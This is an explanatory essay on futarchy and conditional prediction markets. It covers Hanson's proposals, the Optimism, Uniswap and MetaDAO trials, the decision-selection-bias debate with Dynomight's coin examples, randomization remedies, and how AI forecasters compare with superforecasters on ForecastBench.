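The gap can also be too small because traders expect the policy to pass eventually. If everyone thinks the legislature will fund preschool next year anyway, the fail market is forecasting the effect of a one-year delay, and the two prices will be nearly the same. Hanson proposes first using the markets to decide whether to promise not to adopt the preschool bill for a long time if it fails now. Once that promise is in force, the fail market forecasts the effect of a long delay rather than a short one.

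Legislators might leave something out of the definition of welfare, and traders would then approve a policy that destroys it. To guard against this, Hanson would let another market veto any proposal that traders expect to lower welfare *as the legislature will define it a year later*. Anyone who notices the omission could bet that the legislature will correct it.

### Twenty-five years is a long time to wait for a payout

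A score that arrives in 25 years can still affect today's price because traders can sell before then. If test scores, attendance or news from other states' preschools make Ana's view more popular, the price will rise towards $65 and she can sell at a profit. But a trader who buys now is therefore partly betting on what other traders will believe next year.

Delay weakens the incentive to get the price right. With interest at 4 percent, the cash prices of $62 and $58 would fall to about $23 and $22, and the gap between them from $4 to $1.50. Hanson proposes pricing the assets in something that earns a return, such as shares in a stock index fund or inflation-linked government bonds. Ana would pay 0.62 of a fund share for an asset that eventually pays 0.64 of a fund share. Her stake grows with the market however the bet turns out, so interest no longer distorts the price. *Can Interest-Bearing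 Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines the closest equivalent for today's exchanges, which is paying interest on open bets.

Interest keeps Ana from losing money by waiting, but she still earns little for being right. If she is correct that the score will be 65, she earns 4.8 percent more than the fund by holding to the end, or less than 0.2 percent a year. Few professional investors would take the risk for that. Laboratory and field studies of election markets suggest that accurate prices often depend on a small group of traders who correct everyone else's mistakes, and these traders are the most likely to find a better use for their time. Hanson admits that the evidence for market accuracy is weakest for long-run movements in overall prices, because risk and delay discourage speculators from correcting them.

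Hanson's simplest definition of welfare is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before, so an agency could never finish measuring it. At 3 percent, nearly half the total weight falls on years more than 25 years away. To avoid measuring welfare forever under every definition a legislature has ever passed, he proposes a rolling rule. Each year's total combines that year's welfare with the next year's total, as the legislature will define it then. The agency can then publish a figure every year, but traders must guess what future legislators will value as well as what will happen.

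### One preschool in a national score

Most decisions are too small to show up in a national score. Suppose a district's preschool raises the earnings of 1,000 former pupils by $2,000 a year each. That adds $2 million a year to a $30 trillion economy, or one part in 15 million. If the national score were proportional to GDP and its asset traded at $50, the preschool would raise the price by about one three-thousandth of a cent, which is too little for traders to notice or for a decision rule to distinguish from noise.

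Hanson suggests two ways to handle decisions as small as whether to build a single stadium. Supporters can propose a general policy that covers many small decisions at once, and that policy can set up its own markets, which use a narrower measure of success. For example, national markets might approve a rule letting any city build a stadium if traders expect the stadium to raise regional welfare or make a profit. Monetary policy would suit this approach particularly well, because economists mostly agree on which outcomes matter. Hanson imagines a score that combines growth, unemployment and inflation over the next 40 quarters, and three markets each week on whether to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them unchanged.

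The effect of a general preschool policy might be just large enough to show in market prices. Suppose a national programme enrolled a quarter of all children and raised their adult earnings by 5 percent, as the lottery preschool did. Earnings nationwide would eventually be 1.25 percent higher, but only after some 60 years, once everyone of working age had been born late enough to attend. At a 3 percent discount rate, this would raise the national score by about 0.4 percent, or 20 cents on a $50 asset. The policy would pass a test like Hanson's only if the spread between buying and selling offers stayed below about 10 cents.

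The national programme could then let each district fund any preschool that traders expect to raise its pupils' earnings at age 30 by at least 3 percent. An effect of that size is easy to see in a price. But a market in earnings would miss some other effects. The three curricula in the follow-up to the Perry Preschool differed mainly in how much delinquency they led to, which the market would reflect only to the extent that delinquency lowers pay. The district would also still have to wait about 25 years to observe earnings at 30. If it instead settles its bets on test scores after five years, it will be paying traders to forecast an early result, and operators will again profit from drilling the test.

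Small markets also need someone to pay for them. Hanson's example fee for proposing a national law is $100,000, repaid tenfold if the law passes. The district would need to set a lower fee to avoid deterring most preschool operators. Hanson also suggests subsidising the markets by about a third of the average value that proposals add. He expects markets that control important decisions to attract plenty of traders anyway, because people who want a particular result will trade to get it and others will profit by trading against them.

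Markets that don't determine policy lack this advantage, and trading on public-interest questions has been thin. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reports that weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccination on the exchange Kalshi averaged only $8,000 each. The price in one of them implied a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass a threshold, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and pushed them past it. Metaculus, a forecasting website without betting, has offered questions of the form "if policy X happens, what will Y be?", but policymakers and other users have not taken them up.

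### The Optimism trial

The most informative public trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, a blockchain network that gives grants of its own currency, OP, to software projects. The grants were meant to raise *total value locked*, the dollar value of what users have deposited with a project, across Optimism and its sister networks. A committee, the Grants Council, normally chooses the projects. In the trial, the council and a play-money betting market run by the company Butter each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and each pick received 100,000 OP. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly 89 percent of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

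| Traders' picks | Predicted rise in value locked over 84 days | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3rd |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top 10 |
| Polynomial | $41 million | Outside the top 10 |

After 84 days, the traders' picks had gained about $32.5 million more than the council's original top five. Both groups included Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference came from the other three projects in each, and mostly from Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked that project sixth, one point short of its cut-off. If the council had picked it, much of the traders' lead would have disappeared.

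The five forecasts were far too high, adding up to $239 million when the realized gain was about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the traders' favourite, stayed at zero. Optimism thinks some forecasters confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of the currency it issues. The council did no better, ranking Rocket Pool second. Optimism also suggests that traders with play money had nothing to lose by inflating their forecasts, and that some may have traded to win a grant for a project they liked. Such errors would matter less if they inflated every forecast equally, since the grants depended only on the ranking, but they would matter a great deal under a rule that funds any project above a fixed threshold.

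The contest also differed from futarchy because forecasters estimated only how much each project would grow if it received the grant, and the grants went to the projects with the highest estimates. Hanson's rule would have compared each estimate with a forecast of the same project's growth without the grant. This comparison would have kept grants from going to thriving projects that didn't need help.

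Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested whether the grants themselves had raised deposits. The projects in fifth and sixth place had almost identical prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth won a grant from the market. The analysis compared projects on either side of that line, using daily data going back to December 2024. The winners appeared to gain deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after allowing for how fast each project had been growing beforehand. The comparison was also less clear-cut because the council had given grants of the same size to five projects that the traders passed over, including Silo, the project in sixth place.

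In a reply to the findings, one participant in the council's ranking complained that members had received a list of names with no plans for how each project would use the money. The participant called the council a poor control group and suggested that choosing projects at random would have made a better comparison. Optimism's foundation answered that it had left the council free to run its usual application process. A council representative wrote in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when counted in ether, the main currency on these networks, so its dollar gain came from rising prices. Both complaints have merit. The trial shows that several hundred mostly inexperienced people with play money chose a list about as good as the council's, on one measure over one spring, but it gives no reason to trust their numerical forecasts.

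Optimism's impact analysis found no reliable sign that the grants had any effect, but Butter advertises that its Optimism market "produced" $22.5 million in deposits, compared with $2.5 million from the council's choices.

### Real money and short horizons

Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, repeated the experiment with real money that July. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer 2025) describes a four-day market, also run on Butter's software, in which forecasters bet a dollar-pegged digital currency on four lending services. The service with the highest forecast of value locked would receive $100,000, and the bets would settle 30 days later. Traders chose Morpho. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh 2025) reports that Morpho's deposits averaged more than $207 million over the following month and that forecasters traded about $70,000 in total.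 That is less than the grant they were deciding and the $250,000 that the Uniswap Foundation had committed to Butter for the project. The foundation was then also paying for other campaigns to attract deposits, including a separate $250,000 for Morpho, so Morpho's growth is weak evidence of what the $100,000 did.

MetaDAO has gone further and uses markets to make its main governance decisions. It is a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared funds through software rules, and it also runs such markets for other DAOs. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains the mechanics, which follow Hanson's split-dollar design. A trader deposits money and receives one claim that applies if a proposal passes and another that applies if it fails. When trading ends, the software compares the average pass and fail prices over the trading period and adopts the proposal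 if the pass price is high enough, for example 3 percent above the fail price.

MetaDAO's traders forecast the price of the organisation's own token. This removes the 25-year wait, because nobody has to announce a score. A trader who wins holds tokens and can sell them the same day. Hanson's example of dismissing a chief executive works the same way, since a share price already reflects investors' guesses about all the company's future profits. The school board has no such asset, because nobody trades shares in its pupils' future earnings.

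A token's price is also a poor guide for organisations whose purpose is something other than raising it. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) studied 13 DAOs that fund scientific research. Their tokens trade so rarely, and follow the wider cryptocurrency market so closely, that the price is little indication of whether the research succeeded. The study recommends forecasting explicit goals instead, such as money raised or a laboratory milestone reached. It also simulated futarchy on one DAO's past decisions and found that it would have made the same choice every time. But the simulation had no traders, and the researchers set the "pass" and "fail" values themselves after the results were known, so the agreement is no evidence that real traders would have chosen correctly in advance.

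MetaDAO has attracted more business than any other decision market, though this measures trading rather than the quality of its decisions. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts its fee income at $2.51 million in the last quarter of 2025. DefiLlama, which counts revenue differently, gives $1.82 million for that quarter and about $530,000 for the third quarter of 2026. The markets don't have complete control, since any three of six designated key-holders can remove or cancel proposals, according to Blockworks. Hanson has called MetaDAO's trials a welcome first after decades of looking for people to try the idea, but he has had a financial interest in it since February 2025, when it hired him as a paid adviser, according to CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025).

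Hanson describes one problem with such organisations that he has not solved. If a group has raised $100 and judges every proposal by how much capital it will attract, someone could offer to invest $1 more in exchange for 60 percent of the ownership. Accepting would raise total capital to $101 if nothing else changed, so traders who forecast honestly should approve. They might reject the offer if they feared that similar deals would scare off future investors, but Hanson is not confident that they would reject it. He tentatively suggests letting early proposals bind later ones, so that the group could vote by market to forbid such deals before anyone offers one.

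## Does a conditional price show what a policy would cause?

Hanson's rule passes a bill when the price in the pass market is clearly above the price in the fail market. Even if both prices are perfect forecasts, the rule can pick the wrong policy. The pass price forecasts welfare in the cases where the bill passes, and those cases may differ from the rest in ways the bill didn't cause.

### A stimulus that passes mainly in recessions

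Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a recession next year. The state's welfare score will be 50 if the recession comes and 70 if it doesn't, and a stimulus bill would add 3 points in either case. Traders set prices now, but legislators vote in six months, when they can see whether the economy is shrinking. They pass the bill in 80 percent of recessions and 20 percent of other years.

| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
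|---|---|---|
| Recession | Score 53 (40% of cases) | Score 50 (10% of cases) |
| No recession | Score 73 (10% of cases) | Score 70 (40% of cases) |

There is a recession four times out of five when the bill passes, so the pass price should be 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 73 = 57. When the bill fails, the economy is healthy four times out of five, so the fail price should be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. Reading the gap as the bill's effect would suggest that the stimulus lowers the outcome by 9 points, when it raises it by 3. Traders have no reason to correct this, because someone who paid 63 in the pass market would lose 6 on average whenever the trade stood.

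The legislature needs to know the expected score if someone imposed the bill whatever the economy was doing, which statisticians write as E[*Y* | do(*A*)]. If *r* is the state of the economy, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]=\sum_r P(r\mid A)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A,r],\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(A)]=\sum_r P(r)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A,r].$$

The conditional price and the causal estimate differ only in the odds of a recession they use as weights. The conditional price uses the odds given that the bill passed, while the causal estimate uses the plain 50-50 odds, which gives 63 with the bill and 60 without it. The two agree when passage gives no information about the economy. Otherwise the price gap includes decision selection bias, which here is large enough to reverse the recommendation.

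### Earlier versions of the objection

Hanson, who invented futarchy, already listed decision selection bias as a potential problem in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), a LessWrong post by Anders_H, gives an example in which voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush fear a nuclear attack by North Korea. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and every trader knows the list. In four of them North Korea's leader survives a rebellion, and each candidate wins two of those four. In the other three a rebel takes over, and Bush wins two of them. The attack comes in one state that Clinton wins and one that Bush wins, and it would come in those two states whoever was president. The risk is therefore 2 in 7 under either candidate. But Clinton wins three states and Bush wins four, so the conditional prices put the risk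 at 1 in 3 under Clinton and 1 in 4 under Bush. Voters who followed the prices would choose Bush to reduce a risk that their choice doesn't affect, even though nobody in the example has private information.

A commenter pointed out that if everyone learned the result of the rebellion before trading ended, the prices for the two candidates would be equal. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the hidden cause becomes known after people trade but before the decision is made.

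Abram Demski's *Futarchy Fix* (2017) is mainly about other weaknesses, such as how betting markets let people profit by causing rare events, though it is often listed as a forerunner. The point closest to this question is in a comment below it. A rich trader can bet that a policy will end badly, which stops anyone from trying it, and then get all the money back.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives an example from a real market that used internet points instead of money. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to air battles and escalation. But they may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other risks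 too. Either belief could produce these prices, but only the first is a reason not to declare a no-fly zone.

Dating the bets carefully solves part of the problem. If traders bet on a company's share price in two years, given that the board fires the chief executive next month, the later price cannot have caused the firing. But suppose a billionaire who has just bought the company is rumoured to hate the chief executive and want to wreck the firm. A firing would suggest that the rumours are true, so the price conditional on a firing would be low even if the chief executive was terrible.

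Marginal Revolution recommends conditional markets on whether Platner would drop out of the Maine race. These would have the same weakness, because his withdrawal might reveal something else, such as a second scandal that only the party knew about.

### Dynomight's argument

In June 2025 Dynomight made the case again, this time calling the flaw fundamental. Dynomight assumes that markets work perfectly, so that a conditional price of 12 cents means a true conditional probability of 12 percent. The argument therefore doesn't depend on thin trading or manipulation. Dynomight then argues that a conditional probability describes what to expect on learning that someone did something, which can differ from what doing it would cause, as in the stimulus example.

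Many defenders of futarchy would accept this objection but answer that it applies only while people make the decisions. If a rule forces the legislature to follow the prices, the legislators' private knowledge no longer matters. Dynomight uses a bent coin to argue that such a rule isn't enough. Suppose you think the coin's chance of heads is 20, 40 or 60 percent, each equally likely, for an average of 40 percent. Someone sells you a contract that pays $1 on heads, but they will scan the coin first and flip it only if its chance of heads is at least 50 percent. Otherwise you get your money back. The bet stands only if the coin is the 60 percent one, so the contract is worth 60 cents to you.

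Now suppose there are other bidders instead of a scanner, and the coin is flipped only if the contract's price closes above 50 cents. If the other bidders know anything you don't, the price is more likely to close above 50 cents when the coin is good. It therefore makes sense to bid more than 40 cents, though probably not much more.

Dynomight's next example shows that this can change which option has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. After a week of bidding, the exchange flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. If you had to flip one now and wanted heads, you would choose A. But if other traders may find out which way B lands, a contract on B is the better buy, because its price will rise and you will collect if B lands heads, and its price will collapse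 and you will get a refund if B lands tails.

Dynomight proves that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem as long as the exchange refunds bets on options whose price falls short. Suppose two bidders both think a coin's price has an even chance of clearing the bar, and that the coin will land heads 60 percent of the time if the price clears it. If the price falls short, one thinks the coin would land heads 30 percent of the time and the other thinks 10 percent, so their overall estimates are 45 and 35 percent. But neither can win or lose anything when bets are refunded, so they will bid the same amount under any payout formula, and the bids cannot reveal that they disagree.

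The proof is sound, but futarchy only requires that the best option have the highest price when the decision is made, not that bids be honest.

### The coin market

Later that year Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, set up an actual version of the two-coin market. The rules promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B soon rose to about 90 percent, far above its 59 percent chance of heads. Another user opened side markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but the gap remained.

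The traders acted sensibly. Anyone who bought B at 90 cents had a 59 percent chance of making 10 cents and otherwise got a refund, so the price should have risen almost to $1. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right at the close, after the reveal. Flipping the coin with the higher closing price gives heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 84 percent of the time, the best possible result. But the earlier prices could mislead. If coin B had only a 10 percent chance of being the good kind, its price before the reveal should still have approached $1, and a person who acted on it would have flipped B instead of a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads.

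Dynomight then described a version in which the closing prices are wrong too. Each day, the exchange draws a number from 1 to 30. If it draws a 1, trading ends, and if it draws a 2, it reveals the nature of coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first. If coin B has the higher price, a bet on it stands whenever trading ends before the reveal or the reveal is good news, which is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5 percent of cases. The bet wins in 59 percent of all cases, so a fair price is 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. If trading ends before the reveal, the exchange therefore flips coin B, the worse coin.

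With the original numbers, this mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. Under these rules, a trick coin with a 45 percent chance of heads would be worth 0.45 ÷ 0.725 = 62 cents and would still beat the 60 percent coin. Whenever trading ended early, the exchange would be choosing a coin 15 percentage points less likely to land heads.

The Manifold newsletter calls the flaw a genuine edge case that depends on artificial conditions: everyone knew the odds of both coins, the reveal had a date, and the market settled itself. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which people guard against without giving up on elections. The known odds matter less than the newsletter suggests, because they only make the error visible. With ordinary policies nobody would know the right answer, so the same bias could go unnoticed. The dated reveal does make the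 effect unusually strong, but news that bears on a policy often arrives before a vote.

The newsletter also reports a test of futarchy in which a user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site, committing to each move before trading began. In each round the site played whichever move had the highest price, and the bets on that move paid out if the site won the series. The site won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a series half the time, so the result provides little evidence about futarchy.

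### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. If no information can arrive between the price and the decision, and the decision depends only on the final prices, then anyone who has seen those prices learns nothing more from the decision, and the conditional price equals the causal estimate.

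Hanson would announce the time of a decision just before making it, and let people with the decision-makers' information trade in the market. For the stimulus bill, the markets would run in the last days before the vote. By then traders would know whether there was a recession, so the prices would be 53 and 50 in a recession or 73 and 70 in a good year, and the gap would be the correct 3 points in both cases.

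Hanson's answer to the random draw is to open new markets just before each possible decision time and add a third option, waiting. This works well for the coins because no news can arrive between the price and the flip, so contracts on flipping today should trade at 60 cents for A and 59 for B. Waiting is worth more, about 72 cents, because half the time the reveal comes first and raises the chance of heads to 84 percent, and otherwise the exchange can still flip A. But every possible decision time needs its own markets with enough traders, and early prices are still unreliable as advice.

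*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, is about decisions made by people who know more than the traders. Hanson's example is a board deciding whether to fire its chief executive. In a simplified version, the company's shares would be worth $62 if the board fires the chief executive. If it doesn't, they would be worth $40 in two of three equally likely situations and $90 in the third. Firing is better on average, at $62 against about $57. But if the board knows which situation it is in, it will keep the chief executive only in the third, so the conditional prices will be $62 for firing and $90 for keeping.

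A board that knows the situation will choose correctly and can ignore the prices, but outsiders who take the prices as evidence, such as shareholders pressing for a change, would be misled.

Hanson says the example is close to a worst case. He redrew the picture with other correlations between the two share values and found that the bias seldom reversed the advice. But this covers one simple model and doesn't show how often real decisions have this structure. He also writes that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

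### Combinatorial markets

Bolton Bailey proposes another market design in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025). In an ordinary conditional market, the exchange cannot let traders withdraw their profits before the decision, because it may have to undo the trades. A combinatorial market never cancels trades. It sells four kinds of share, one for each pairing of a decision with a good or bad result. The probability of a good result given a decision is the price of the share for that pairing divided by the total price of both shares for that decision.

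In the two-coin market with a guaranteed reveal, a share that pays if the exchange flips B and gets heads is worth 59 cents, and one that pays if it flips B and gets tails is worth nothing.

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of heads if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange flips A | 24.6 cents | 16.4 cents | 60% |
| Exchange flips B | 59 cents | 0 cents | 100% |

Dividing these prices gives the same conditional probability as before, so the bias is unchanged. Bolton Bailey says that the proposal leaves the causal debate aside. But a careful reader can also learn from the prices how likely the exchange is to flip each coin, and so see that B's 100 percent applies only to the 59 percent of cases where the news is good.

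In the comments, Bolton Bailey concedes another limit, which also applies to conditional markets. Someone who knows only that option A is better than option B cannot make a safe profit from that knowledge, because each bet's payoff depends on how good A or B is by itself and on which one people choose.

### Deciding at random

Medical researchers separate cause from correlation by randomly assigning who gets a drug, and the same method works in a market. Dynomight's 2022 version uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the exchange refunds everyone and the decision-maker can choose freely, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss determines the decision.

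*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes the same scheme, but with a random decision in only one of every 1,000 cases. EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would most like to learn you had taken. The scheme gives the right answer in both examples. A bet on coin B would stand only if B was picked at random, regardless of what anyone had learned about the coin, so before the reveal B would trade at 59 cents and A at 60. In the stimulus example, the prices would be 63 and 60.

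Some decisions should never be made at random, and Dynomight gives the example of NATO deciding on a no-fly zone. Randomizing one decision in 1,000 would pick the worse of two options in about one case in 2,000. The random draw could also give bad ideas a lower chance, as long as the chances don't depend on the market prices.

The larger cost is persuading people to trade. In the preschool example, Ana expected to make $3 on a $62 purchase. If her trade stands only once in 1,000 times, she has to put up $62,000 to expect the same $3. Similarly, a sponsor willing to spend $10,000 to attract traders would have to offer $10 million, which it would almost always get back. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* estimates that an insurer would take on this obligation for about $10,010, since the expected payment is $10,000.

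Critics in the comments replied that setting aside such sums is expensive. At 4 percent interest, keeping $10 million idle for a month costs about $33,000, more than three times the insurer's price. An insurer that covers thousands of these markets could hold much less, because it would have to pay out on only a few at once.

Traders can economise in a similar way. A sponsor could open 1,000 markets on different questions and promise that exactly one, chosen at random, will stand. Ana could then pledge the same $62,000 in all of them, because she can lose money in only one. This makes the larger stake affordable, but she still expects only $3 from each question and has to study all 1,000.

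Dynomight's other proposal makes better use of the random cases. A funder would collect 100 proposals for expensive medical or social trials, open a market on the result of each, and pay for five chosen at random. It would refund the bets on the other 95 and use the prices in those markets to choose ten more trials to run. The random trials are worth running anyway, so choosing at random does much less harm than it would in a legislature.

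Another option is to decide at random only occasionally and enlarge the bets when that happens. In the two-coin market, the exchange could flip the coin with the higher price nine times in ten, and the other coin one time in ten, with bets nine times as large. Traders could no longer count on a refund when their coin turned out badly, so coin B would trade at 59 cents. Dynomight's proof about payouts doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the exchange always refunds bets on an option whose price falls short.

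Hanson suggests having the system randomly reject 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept. A reader asked whether this would help unless bets counted only in the randomly rejected cases. The stimulus bill example suggests that it would help little. If 5 percent of the bills that would otherwise have passed were blocked at random, most failures would still happen in good years, and the fail price would drop only from 66 to 65.4. A separate market that paid out only when the bill was randomly blocked would have a price of 54, because those cases have the same mix of recessions and good years as the bills that passed. The price in the pass market is 57, so the gap is 3 points, which is the true effect. This method estimates what a policy does when the system wants to adopt it, but not the effects of policies that the system would turn down.

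*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* also argues that real life already supplies some of the randomness. Investors who thought the US government might not back down over its 2025 tariffs sold shares, even though a sensible government would have responded to the fall. The post estimates that the fall was only about a tenth as large as it would have been if investors had expected the tariffs to last. That figure is a guess, and a government's unpredictable choices are not the same as random ones, because they may have causes that also affect the economy.

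### Beliefs that create the bias

Hanson's remedy relies on prices making the decision. Some critics of futarchy argue that traders' beliefs can then create the bias even if officials have no hidden information. Suppose someone proposes a monument to prosperity that would lower the welfare score by 1 point. Without it, the score will be 70 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely. If traders believe that the market approves such monuments in 75 percent of good times and 25 percent of bad times, they should price the score at 64 if the monument is approved and 55 if it is rejected, so the market would approve it despite the harm. A useful bailout could be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

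If the pass and fail prices always closed at 64 and 55, the market would approve every monument, and approval would not indicate whether times were good. For the belief to be true, prices have to respond to news, with the pass price rising to 69 in good times while the fail price stays at 50. A trader who knows that times are good could then buy in the fail market until its price passed 69. The monument would fail, and her contracts would be worth 70. If she ran out of money first, the exchange would refund her, so she would risk little more than the interest on her money. Someone should do this in a busy market, but the belief could last in a thin one, or where each trader has only a faint idea of how the economy is doing.

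Deciding a few cases at random wouldn't break the link between approval and good times. If a coin toss settled 5 percent of cases, approval in good times would fall only from 75 to 73.75 percent. Letting bets stand only in the cases settled by coin toss should remove the bias, because the result of a toss doesn't depend on whether times are good. The critics argue that the bias will return once officials regularly act on such prices, because traders will take that into account. It is hard to see how, since the officials' choices affect only the cases in which the exchange refunds every bet. The critics' stronger objection is that a company could push up the price of its own proposal with bets that the exchange will nearly always refund.

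### Asking an AI for the causal effect

Scott Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, that asking an AI forecaster avoids the need for contracts. Traders bet on whatever a market's settlement rule specifies, and no rule can express a causal question because nobody ever sees the same country with and without the policy. An AI system isn't trying to win money from the person asking, so it can be told to estimate what the choice would cause and to ignore what the choice would reveal.

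Alexander imagines the Democratic Party deciding whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A forecaster might reason that the party would choose Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly in an economic crisis, when voters would be blaming the Republicans anyway. The forecaster might then give her a 90 percent chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50 percent, even if Newsom would do better in any given situation. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, added explicitly causal forecasts after Alexander sent it a draft.

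For the stimulus bill, a good answer from such a system would be 63 and 60, with no random decisions and no $62,000 stakes, but it would be hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose the AI forecasts 63 for many similar bills, and legislatures pass them mostly in recessions. The scores after passage will average 57, so the AI will look 6 points too optimistic even though it answered the causal question correctly. Under squared-error scoring, its average penalty will be 36 points higher than that of a rival who said 57. Training a system on the results of policies that governments chose to adopt would reward the rival's answer. An excellent record on ordinary conditional questions therefore doesn't show that a system can answer causal ones.

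Randomized trials allow a fair test, because random assignment makes the conditional and causal answers the same. A school board could ask an AI forecaster for the effects of 200 preschool programmes, hold admission lotteries at ten of them, and compare the forecasts with the results. The board would have to choose the ten at random and keep the choice secret until the forecasts were in. Traders would need large stakes to make all 200 programmes worth studying, since most of their bets would be cancelled, whereas the AI costs about the same per question whether or not anyone checks the answer. The board could soon check the forecasts of attendance, but not those of adult earnings. Forecasts about a national stimulus are even harder to test, since a government can't easily give the stimulus to a random half of the country.

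## How accurate AI and human forecasts are, over weeks and over years

A school board can't check a forecast of adult earnings for 25 years, so it has to judge the forecaster by answers to other questions. Suppose an AI system or a panel of people has an excellent record on questions that settled within months. To trust the same forecaster about a preschool, the board has to accept four claims:

1. The forecaster really is accurate on questions that settle within months.
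2. It would be about as accurate without a betting market to copy.
3. It stays accurate when the answer is decades away.
4. It can predict what a policy would change, as well as what will happen.

Researchers have tested short-run accuracy on thousands of questions. They have some evidence about copying and about policy effects, and very little about decades.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

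In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts. Their predictions were barely better than chance (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later identified a small group of people, the superforecasters, who did much better. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench.

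Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round are *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates with public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half are *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. These are more often about one-off events. Epoch AI points out that no model can have learned the answers in training, because all the questions are about the future.

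Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others. Harford contrasts whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks with whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. The institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If the price was 80 percent and the event happened, the market's squared error was 0.04. A forecaster who gave 90 percent would have an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market, while one who gave 60 percent would have 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12, which is worse. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

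Since March 2026 the institute has converted the results to a scale called the Brier Index. With *B* as the adjusted Brier score, after adding back the average difficulty of the questions, the index is

$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right).$$

Harford reports forecasting scores from autumn 2026 on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. Harford's example of a 68.9 score is a forecaster who gives a 68.9 percent chance to each event that happens and 31.1 percent to each that doesn't. That is far better than guessing, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty even on questions that settle soon.

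### Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's program breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

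Cassi's p-value in the institute's test was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41 percent of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. High p-values don't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can hide a real difference. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have settled, and those 57 count for as much in their overall score as 521 dataset questions. The institute says the overlapping margins of error suggest parity more than an AI lead.

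The superforecasters' answers also date from July 2024, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this "grows less reliable over time". It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 and was still gathering them in mid-October, when Harford was still quoting the comparison with 2024.

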